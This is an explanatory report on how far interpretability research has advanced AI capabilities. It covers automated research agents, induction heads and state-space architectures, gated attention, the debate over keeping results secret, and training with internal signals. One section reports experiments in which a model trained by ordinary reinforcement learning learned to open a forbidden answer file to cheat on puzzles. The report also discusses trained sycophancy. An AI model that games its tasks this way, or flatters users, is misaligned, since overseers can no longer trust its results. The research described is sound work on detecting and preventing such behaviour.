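*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. The models chose tasks and methods similar to those in the papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. These were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed.

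Models seem to do better at choosing the next step in work already under way. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made the right choice in 59.7% of research and engineering decisions. Each pair of options was shown in both orders, and an answer counted only if the model chose it both times, so random guessing would score about 25% rather than 50%.

Anthropic also took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unproductive direction, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude model that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. This suggests that models' judgment is improving. It doesn't show that they have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

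### Why the same agents could help interpretability

Automated researchers' poor judgment about what to try is also a reason for them to use interpretability. An agent that can find the part of a model responsible for a failure may need to test fewer remedies. Until now, finding that part has usually taken a lot of skilled human labor, which is scarce. Balsam argues that agents suit the work unusually well because it consists of forming and testing many hypotheses about a system too complex for anyone to keep in mind. The Cognitive Revolution reports that at a one-day event at Goodfire, staff using Silico removed half the weights from models with no loss of performance, and one person invented a tool for extracting features.

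Agents lower the cost of both interpretability and trial and error, but they may help interpretability more. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary experiment needs $1,000 of human labor and $1,000 of compute, while an interpretability study needs $10,000 of labor and the same compute. The interpretability study then costs 5.5 times as much as the experiment. If agents do the same work in the same number of hours, the experiment falls from $2,000 to about $1,030 and the interpretability study from $11,000 to about $1,270, which is only about a quarter more. Since agents don't remove the need for compute, an interpretability study that lets developers skip a large training run could easily save more than it costs.

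This assumes that agents can do interpretability research well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, agents may produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Explanations of how a model works could easily contain such errors. Researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the network, but only in some of the situations the model will meet. It is still uncertain whether agents that label neurons can reliably explain a whole model.

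Automated trial and error probably works better than interpretability when experiments are short and success is easy to measure, as in the August study. Interpretability is more useful when each attempt needs a long training run, or when a model can pass the available tests without really improving. Much of the work on the most advanced models fits that description, so automating research doesn't clearly make understanding models less valuable.

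### Who gets the credit when agents use interpretability

Agents in the August study already used interpretability as one tool among many. About 24% of the 1,601 methods they proposed used activation steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in a model's activations. In the main search for a way to reduce sycophancy, 74% did, including the winner. It pushed a copy of the model away from the sycophantic pattern, then trained the original to predict the same next words as the corrected copy. This kind of training reduces

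Σ_w p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the probability that the copy gives to word w and q(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every word.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with fewer methods available. The agents achieved 4.5% of the possible improvement when they could use only ordinary training on example answers, and 18.7% when they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, but not steer the copy. With no restrictions on the type of method, the agents achieved 26.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the last increase mainly to steering, although the restricted searches also excluded several other methods. They ran each search only once, so the exact figures could partly reflect chance.

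If automated researchers someday produce most AI progress and often use interpretability in this way, one could reasonably argue that automation would be the main driver. Agents would choose whichever tool worked best, and without interpretability they would use something else and lose only part of the gain. The big change from earlier years would be the supply of cheap research labor.

One can also reasonably credit the methods rather than whoever applies them, just as people credit the transformer without asking how many engineers worked on it. Interpretability would then be the main driver if the same agents, with the same compute, lost more of their capability gains without access to a model's internals than without any other method. The sycophancy result would not meet that standard even if it were a measure of capability, because going from 18.7% to 26.4% accounts for 29% of the total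 improvement, while training the model to match a frozen copy accounts for 54%.

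## Has interpretability already produced better architectures?

Activation steering gave automated researchers a modest improvement on one safety problem. A better network design could help far more, as the transformer did, and Potts argues that interpretability has already led to several such designs. His examples include H3 and Based, two alternatives to the transformer that came from a discovery about how transformers recall earlier text. This is the best-documented case of researchers studying the internals of one kind of network and then building a different one.

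### Induction heads and the recall problem

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its central operation is attention. At each token, an attention head compares that token with the ones before it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average information from those tokens.

Suppose a model reads "A 2 B 7 C 4 A". The natural continuation is 2, because 2 followed A last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how transformers solve such problems with a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of the 2 also records that A came before. At the second A, the other head, called an induction head, attends to the position that records a preceding A and makes the token there,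 2, more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw in training.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, the models suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced this ability. In large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability is only correlational.

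Attention is expensive on long texts because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

x_i = F · x_{i−1} + G · u_i

y_i = H · x_i

Here u_i is the input at token i, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and F, G and H are matrices that the model learns in training. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

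y_i = Σ_n H · Fⁿ · G · u_{i−n}

so the weight on an earlier token depends only on n, its distance from the current one. Such a layer can learn to copy the token five places back, which gives the right answer for "A 2 B 7 C 4 A". But in "A 2 B 7 C 4 D 9 A" the 2 is seven places back, and the layer can't adjust because it never compares the two As.

Other parts of a network can partly make up for this. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, trained small two-layer models on recall of this kind and on a related task, in which the model had to repeat whatever token had followed a special marker. S4D and Gated State Spaces were the earlier state space models:

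| Design | Recall | Token after a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 5% |
| S4D | 86% | 36% |
| Gated State Spaces | 78% | 7% |
| H3 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

### How H3 added the missing operation

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. H3, their new layer, provides both by multiplying signals together:

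output = Q ⊙ Diag( Shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Shift is a state space model that holds the most recent tokens, and Diag is one that can hold information for the rest of the text. A simplified version that tracks only what follows A shows how this works:

| Step | A | 2 | B | 7 | C | 4 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
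| Is this token A? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Was the previous token A? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the token's value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep in memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiply by "is this token A?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The layer produces 2 at the second A, no matter how much text comes in between. The shift does the same job as the first attention head in the transformer's circuit, and the final multiplication does the matching.

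Fu and colleagues compared models on real text by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Among models with about 125 million weights, a transformer scored 20.6, H3 scored 21.0 and the better of the two earlier state space models scored 24.0. H3 therefore closed almost nine tenths of the gap between that earlier model and the transformer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap.

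Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid with two attention layers and H3 for the rest. It scored 19.6, better than the transformer, but a hybrid of two attention layers and Gated State Spaces scored 19.8. So once a model had a little attention to handle recall, H3's improvement over the older design shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2.

Interpretability made a specific contribution to H3 by giving Fu and colleagues a reason to design for a toy recall task. They drew on Olsson and colleagues' argument that the task reflects most of a transformer's ability to learn from context. The task itself already existed, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it. They borrowed H3's multiplications from linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that uses less compute.

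### Hyena, Based and the cost of long texts

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalized H3 to any number of alternating steps. In each step, the model takes a weighted sum over all earlier tokens, with weights that depend on distance, and multiplies the result by another version of the input. They chose their test tasks based on mechanistic interpretability research, including the work on induction heads. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less training compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, equal to about seven weeks of progress if training compute grows fivefold a year. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Hyena ran 100 times as fast as optimized attention.

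Hyena and H3 did not match the quality of a stronger transformer. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 models trained on the same data. At about 360 million weights, the transformer reached a perplexity of 9.4 (lower is better), Hyena 10.1 and H3 10.4. Across the designs compared, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase, which made up only 6.4% of the text. A transformer with 70 million weights predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

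This was surprising because H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests almost perfectly. The tests were too easy because they required only one recall, at a fixed place, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols, while real text requires many recalls at varying distances from a vocabulary of many thousands. Interpretability had pointed researchers to the right ability, but they discovered how far the new designs still fell short by comparing predictions on ordinary text, without looking inside the models.

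Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, then introduced Based, which combines two kinds of attention. It uses exact attention on a short window of recent tokens, for example the last 64, and linear attention on everything before. Ordinary attention weights an earlier token by exp(q · k), where q comes from the current token and k from the earlier one. Linear attention replaces this with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function, and this lets the model rearrange the sum:

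Σ_j (φ(q) · φ(k_j)) v_j = φ(q) · Σ_j φ(k_j) v_jᵀ

The sum on the right doesn't involve q, so the model can update it once per token instead of going back over the whole text.

A version of Based with 1.3 billion weights generated text about 24 times as fast as a transformer. It also beat Mamba, then the strongest alternative to the transformer, by 6.2 percentage points on tasks that depend on recall. But on one task, extracting facts from documents, it scored 24% while the transformer scored 73%.

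No cleverer design could fully remove this weakness. Suppose a text lists N names, each paired with 0 or 1, and the model may have to recall any of them. There are 2^N possible lists, so its memory needs at least N bits to tell them apart. A model whose memory stays the same size must therefore fail once the text is long enough. The designs differ in how they trade this off against cost:

| Design | Work to read N tokens | Memory while writing |
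|---|---|---|
| Attention | N² | Grows with N |
| H3 | N log N | Fixed |
| Hyena | N log N | Grows with N |
| Based | N | Fixed |
| Mamba | N | Fixed |

If a text grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, computation rises 10,000-fold for attention, about 170-fold for H3 and Hyena, and 100-fold for Based and Mamba.

### Whether today's hybrid models descend from this work

Since 2025, several developers have released large models that keep some attention layers for recall but mostly use layers that need less compute than attention. This arrangement worked best in the H3 experiments. Some of the developers owe it to research on induction heads, and others do not.

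The connection between interpretability and architecture is clearest for Nvidia's Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a network made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which use only part of their weights on each token), with a few attention layers, and cites Tri Dao and Albert Gu for Mamba-2. Earlier state space models used the same matrices at every token. Gu and Dao's original design, *Mamba* (2023), made several of these matrices depend on the current token, so the model can selectively keep or discard information. Gu and Dao used an induction task to explain why this was necessary, citing Olsson and colleagues, and built their network block partly from H3. Dao was also an author of H3 and Hyena. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the hybrid to 550 billion weights, and Nvidia kept the hybrid design for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

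The connection is weaker for Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models. Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen3-Next gives the usual reason for a hybrid, that linear attention is fast but weak at recall. It says Gated DeltaNet was chosen for the linear-attention layers on the basis of systematic experiments. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents its own layer, Kimi Delta Attention, as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, and its abstract doesn't mention induction heads or H3.

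These layers perform recall quite directly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model that uses Kimi Delta Attention, explains that at each token the layer looks up the value stored under the current key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference. Leaving out the part that lets old information fade, the update is

S_new = S + β · (v − S · k) · kᵀ

where S is the memory, k the key, v the new value and β the strength of the correction. If β is 1 and k has length 1, then S_new · k = v. So if a text first gives "A 2" and later "A 5", the layer replaces the 2 with the 5, whereas plain linear attention would add the two together. But this correction, known as the delta rule, dates from 1960, and researchers applied it to linear attention early in 2021, before Anthropic described induction heads.

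Kimi Linear, one of these hybrids, beat a full-attention version trained with the same recipe on every task that Zhang and colleagues tested. It also used up to 75% less memory for past tokens, as expected when only one layer in four stores them, and generated text up to six times as fast after a million tokens. These gains matter more now than they did in 2022, because reasoning models and agents produce very long texts, both in use and during reinforcement learning. But they mostly reduce the cost of running a model, so they can't be compared directly with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

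The hybrids are also common among open models. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba combined Gated DeltaNet with attention in all its models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, and that a preview of Qwen4 keeps Gated DeltaNet while making the attention layers more efficient. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar.

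### Cases from image models

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to show which patterns in an image activate each part of a network. They applied it to AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest the year before, and saw that its first layer had learned mostly very fine and very coarse patterns and that its second layer contained distortions. They attributed these problems to large filters that moved across the image in big steps. Using smaller filters and smaller steps cut the error rate of a single network by about 1.7 percentage points, and Potts counts the result as a state-of-the-art classifier. Later image networks, including the influential ResNet of 2015, used the same smaller filter size and step in their first layer. Vision transformers have since replaced this kind of layer with one that cuts the image into patches.

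Image generators used to produce faint checkerboard patterns. In 2016 Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Chris Olah traced these to the operation that enlarges an image inside the network. If each input value spreads over three output pixels and the next value starts two pixels along, the output pixels alternately receive one contribution and two. In two dimensions the counts are one, two and four, which makes a checkerboard. They proposed enlarging the image first and applying the filter afterwards, and Stable Diffusion's image decoder works this way. The diagnosis came from the arithmetic of the layer and from looking at its output, with little help from the study of what trained networks have learned.

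Register tokens are a better example. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that large vision transformers produced unusually strong activations at a few patches of dull background. Probes showed that these patches had lost information about their own part of the image and held information about the whole image instead. The network seemed to be using them as scratch space. Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the strange activations disappeared from the patches. Scores on ordinary recognition tasks rose only slightly, but methods that locate objects from a model's internal maps improved much more. Meta has included registers in later vision models such as DINOv3. An observation about activations therefore led directly to a lasting design change, although the gain in capability was small.

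### From attention sinks to gated attention

Language models have a similar quirk. Because attention weights must add up to one, a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its baseline model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

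Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X · W)

where Y is the head's output, X is the model's representation of the current token, W is learned, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to contribute can now close its gate. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%, and the largest activations in the network shrank by about 90%. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, while adding the same number of weights as extra attention heads improved it only to 5.95.

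Qiu and colleagues trained more than 30 variants, with gates of different kinds in different places, chose the one that scored best, and only then investigated why it worked. In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had instead started from a problem inside the network. They studied heads that were learning to do nothing and added gates for that reason, though mainly to make models easier to compress.

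Removing attention sinks seems to explain only part of the gain. A gate placed instead on the values that a head averages achieved over three quarters of the improvement in perplexity but left 30% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues think that gates also help by letting each head compute a wider range of functions. Removing the sink seems more important for very long texts. When the researchers extended their models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the baseline scored 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, the longest length used in training, their scores were almost equal.

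Some of the benefit may shrink with scale. In models with 1.7 billion weights, the gate improved perplexity by 0.095 after training on 400 billion tokens and by 0.05 after 3.5 trillion, although the training settings also differed. The gate also made training more stable, which allowed higher learning rates and may matter more in large runs. The published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate, and according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), so do the attention layers of Qwen3.5 models with up to 397 billion weights.

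### The dispute over credit

Magdalena Wache brought H3 to the attention of AI safety researchers in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post. She thought H3 gave some support to the worry that interpretability could make models more capable. She didn't expect H3 or Hyena themselves to speed up AI much, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

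The safety researcher Lawrence Chan replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but as far as Chan knew, none of those had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. Chan thought the Bitter Lesson applied to almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks. When a reader asked about exceptions besides attention, Chan named residual connections (which let information skip layers), better position encodings and layer normalization. In Wache's favor, Chan added that because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect.

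Chan was right about H3, which no leading model uses. Arora and colleagues later found that an H3 model with about 360 million weights scored under 1% on the document task, while a transformer of the same size scored 58%. But Nemotron 3 Ultra consists largely of layers descended from Mamba, so it's now harder to argue that nothing inspired by interpretability lasts at scale.

Other people in the debate deny that interpretability has led to any major capability gain that wouldn't have happened without it. They also warn against trusting a paper's claims about its own technique, and Hyena's record supports that warning. Their denial is plausible even for Mamba, because someone would probably have built a similar model without interpretability. Networks had used input-dependent gates since the LSTM of 1997, the simplest forms of the recall task were decades old, and comparing predictions on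 ordinary text was enough to reveal the recall gap. Research on induction heads may have led to Mamba sooner, perhaps by months, but nobody can measure this.

Another reply is that most of interpretability's influence doesn't show up as specific inventions. On this view, Olah's work shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook improves research that never cites it. A skeptic answered that the intuitions that matter most for capabilities seem to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example. Both could be right, since a textbook can be useful to everyone without being the reason for any particular discovery. But influence that nobody can trace is poor evidence for a forecast, because we can't tell whether it is large or negligible.

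How many successes interpretability has had also depends on which sense of the word one uses:

| Case | Narrow sense | Broad sense | In current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3, Hyena and Mamba | Partly | Yes | Nemotron, through Mamba-2 |
| Zeiler and Fergus | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Checkerboard patterns | No | Doubtful | Some image generators |
| Register tokens | Partly | Yes | Some vision models |
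| Gated attention | No | Partly | Qwen |

In the narrow sense, induction heads are the only strong case among language models. Researchers identified the circuit and tested it by intervention, and their work inspired a design that imitates its steps, though later designers relied mostly on ordinary experiments. In the broad sense there are more cases, and Potts would add informal studies of attention sinks. These cases support the claim that interpretability helps at the margin, and if hybrids become standard in the best models, they might also support the claim that interpretability is one important source of gains. None of the contributions is close to large enough to make interpretability a main driver of AI progress.

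Interpretability may also contribute more to architectures in the future than it has so far. One commenter, recalling a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, suggested that trying out changes will become too expensive as models grow, and that researchers will then turn to interpretability for ideas. These trials can be expensive. Each of the Qwen team's main comparisons required training a model with 15 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of text.

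### Whether successes would become public

If interpretability did produce a large improvement, some of the people best placed to find it might not publish it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research, but he argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep their work private once it could significantly advance capabilities. In 2023 he guessed that the field wasn't close to that point, but he expected that if it ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first. He proposed sharing results within a network of people committed to not using them to build more powerful models.

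Wache called the effect on capabilities a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, and suggested learning from how military researchers share results. But she also thought interpretability was probably crucial for safety and that secrecy would greatly slow it down.

Critics think this drawback outweighs the benefits of secrecy. One commenter on Soares's post argued that interpretability depends largely on tools, which get better when thousands of people use them and make small improvements. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. Another said that if only worried researchers hold back, people who aren't worried will build the fastest-advancing systems. A participant in the H3 discussion thought barriers to publishing were toxic for a young field whose results were still far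 from dangerous.

Secrecy also makes the public record harder to interpret. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that interpretability has already produced a major gain inside some company. Seeing no such gain in public would lower that probability to about 17% if 80% of such gains became public, but only to about 44% if 20% did. Goodfire has said that it is holding back some methods, so the 20% case is plausible.

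But companies also keep quiet about improvements in data, training and hardware, for commercial reasons. This secrecy makes every source of progress look smaller, so it gives no reason to think that interpretability's share is larger than it appears. Only a policy aimed specifically at interpretability, such as the one Soares proposes, would hide its successes more than those of other research. Open models limit what such a policy could hide, since anyone can examine the architecture of a Qwen or Nemotron model, although the architecture doesn't reveal how its designers got the idea.

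## Does training with internal signals beat ordinary training?

Interpretability has influenced network design mostly through research that had other aims. Goodfire proposes a more direct approach, in which developers would use what they can read inside a model to decide what it learns. In 2026, Goodfire and others published experiments testing this idea. Most changed models' behavior rather than their capabilities, and few compared the approach with a strong alternative given the same compute.

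### A reward for fewer hallucinations

Language models often state false facts with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. Reinforcement learning could discourage this, but something has to check each claim, which is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a model's own activations to do most of the checking. They worked with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first labeled claims in Gemma's answers as true or false and attempted corrections as good or bad. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. The training loop then ran as follows:

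1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe finds the claims that someone could check, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false.
3. When a claim looks false, Gemma gets it back and chooses whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, then writes the new wording.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose weights never change, reads the new wording. A probe on the copy's activations estimates how likely it is that the rewrite solved the problem.
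5. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, and reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma's weights to earn more of it.

Goodfire advertises a 58% reduction in hallucinations as a result of training, but much of that reduction depends on probes that keep monitoring Gemma's answers after training. After 360 training steps, the model on its own made only 10% fewer false claims. Inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which added 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves added 13. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose among them. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, already achieved a reduction of roughly 30%.

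Gemma's answers contained about 63 checkable claims both before and after training, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These benchmarks may not be very sensitive, since the researchers measured the original Gemma at 23.3 on a mathematics test where Google reports 83.8. The training seems to have made Gemma more careful but not more capable.

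The cost comparison is more impressive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the same steps. But nobody trained a model with Gemini's rewards to see how much better they were, and training the probes required labels from Gemini. Developers could also use those labels to train an ordinary reward model that reads only text, which would avoid paying Gemini at every step. The researchers argue that probes need fewer labels and are harder to exploit because they are simple, but they didn't test a text-only reward model.

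The researchers did run a weaker comparison, in which Gemma wrote up to 256 corrections for each false claim. Using the probes to choose among them gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's own ratings. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about its mistakes that it doesn't use well when asked. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, suggests that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or that the model may check facts in a part of the network with little influence on what it writes. If models have other abilities that they use poorly, this kind of training could bring them out cheaply.

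### Rewarding how a model reaches its answer

On November 5, 2026, Goodfire released a more ambitious set of experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to reward a model for solving a task in the right way. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. They told it only a range that contained the target and instructed it not to open a second file, which gave the exact target. A correct answer on the n-th attempt earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, whether or not the model had cheated.

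With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations that separates cheating from honest work. They scored each attempt along this direction, compared it with the others in a group of 32, and changed the reward to

new reward = old reward − 0.4 · s

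where s is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's score exceeds the group's average. Suppose one attempt copies the target and succeeds at once, while another takes two honest tries. Ordinary training prefers the cheat, by 1.0 to 0.9. If s is +1 for the cheat and −1 for the honest attempt, the rewards become 0.6 and 1.3. (The penalty is smaller when the rewards in a group vary little.)

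Every version of this method nearly eliminated cheating, and the model then solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty along a random direction had no such effect. Discarding attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

Fel and colleagues then tested the same models on chess puzzles, again with a forbidden answer file, without training them on chess:

| Training on number puzzles | Opened the chess answers | Solved honestly |
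|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

Some of this improvement reflects greater ability as well as greater honesty. The untrained model left the answer file alone in 70% of episodes and succeeded in about 37% of those (26% of all episodes). The models trained with the penalty succeeded in a considerably larger share of their honest episodes. But ordinary training might have produced the same improvement if the researchers had removed the answer file from the number puzzles, and they don't report this comparison. The best result also required extra compute because it used a frozen model with 35 billion weights, which was larger than the model being trained.

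The number puzzles are a weaker test of ability because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could score perfectly by always choosing that number.

The experiment also used a kind of cheating that is easy to detect. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* finds little advantage in probes when anyone can verify the cheating from a model's output. Subtler cheating, which probes might catch, almost never appeared during training, so reinforcement learning had little chance to strengthen it. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more natural test, with a loophole that models find without any prompting about cheating, whereas the instructions in the Goodfire experiment drew attention to the forbidden file. Still, one version of the penalty used examples of cheating on ordinary programming tasks, so developers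 may not need examples of each new loophole.

It is also unclear whether the method works in the best models. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME) that the tested models were about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University who commented on a draft of the paper, told Booth that the technique could be a breakthrough. She said its practical value depends partly on whether the improvements justify the work people must do to find and interpret the right patterns.

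### A case where the usual remedies failed

Fel and colleagues' strongest comparison with other methods is an experiment on sycophancy. After a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, Ai2's OLMo 3 becomes much more likely to give in when a user wrongly disputes its answer. The cause is hard to find in the data. A language model that read the replies judged fewer than 1% to be sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. But a large model wrote most of the preferred replies and a small model wrote most of the rejected ones, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. OLMo seems to learn the general difference between the two models, including sycophancy that hardly shows in any single reply.

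The researchers left the data unchanged and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · average of [ (∇s · v) · (z · v) ]²

Here z is the activation at one layer, v is the sycophancy direction, s measures how strongly the model prefers one reply to the other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor ∇s · v measures how fast the preference changes as sycophancy increases, and z · v measures how much sycophancy is present. Their product estimates how much sycophancy contributes to the preference. The penalty still allows the model to recognize sycophancy, as long as this doesn't affect which reply it prefers.

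With this penalty, OLMo kept nearly all the benchmark gains from the training stage while its sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level. Rewarding less sycophantic replies, filtering the data and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces the benefits of training along with the harm. The penalty also worked at similar strengths in OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion weights. This is good evidence that an internal signal can do something the usual remedies can't, at least within this range of sizes. But the penalty only preserved abilities that ordinary training had produced.

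Using model internals was not enough by itself, since rewards and data filters based on the same kind of probe failed, and several other versions of the penalty did poorly. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of filter, in which a classifier scores each example for an unwanted concept and developers remove the high-scoring examples or give them less weight. Filtering can work only if the examples reveal the concept. In the OLMo experiment, removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

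Preventative steering, which did moderately well on OLMo, comes from independent work on persona vectors. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, calculated a direction for a trait such as sycophancy by taking the average activations for replies that showed the trait and subtracting the average for replies that didn't. They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, while adding this direction to the models' activations. This limited the growth of the trait and mostly preserved general knowledge.

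Other independent methods also work mainly by restricting what a model learns:

- Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout a training run. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used it on models trained to write insecure code and cut malicious answers to unrelated questions about tenfold, in models with up to 32 billion weights.
- Gradient routing lets selected data update only a selected part of the network. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2024) used it in small models to confine an ability to one part, which they could then delete.
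- Patterning works backward from a desired internal structure to the training data that would produce it. George Wang and Daniel Murfet (2026) changed the weight given to different examples and thereby sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads in a small language model.

Patterning is the most relevant of these to the forecast, because a developer who can make useful circuits form earlier might save compute. So far it has worked only at a small scale, where training takes little compute anyway.

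Fel and colleagues also improved accuracy directly by stopping image models from using misleading clues. One model had to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a drain, and in the training images, all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and no others did. Ordinary training therefore produced a model that looked for the drain. The model was tested on four groups of patients, including one with a drain but no collapsed lung. Its accuracy on the worst group was 33%, compared with 56% for a model trained on balanced data. An AI agent then labeled features from a sparse autoencoder and picked out those that looked irrelevant to the disease. Several versions of training that penalized the model for relying on these features matched or beat training on balanced data.

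This partly answers Saphra's concern about human effort, because nobody had to tell the agent which images contained a drain. But the method used 600 extra images chosen so that drains and collapsed lungs didn't always occur together. With only 25 patients in each test group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The experiment also trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, so it doesn't show that a large model would learn better.

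### Results closer to capability

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks that a model can solve sometimes but not always. If it always succeeds or always fails, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Vmax and Goodfire, describes PROPEL, a method that trains one model to write such tasks for another. PROPEL aims for tasks that the second model, the solver, gets right in one to three of eight attempts.

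Testing every new task on the solver is expensive, and for software tasks a single attempt can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues ran these tests once on an initial collection of tasks and trained a probe to predict the results from a frozen copy of the task-writing model. The probe then supplied the rewards. On programming puzzles for a solver with 3 billion weights, this nearly doubled the share of useful tasks:

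| Training of the task writer | Useful tasks | Solver attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | None |
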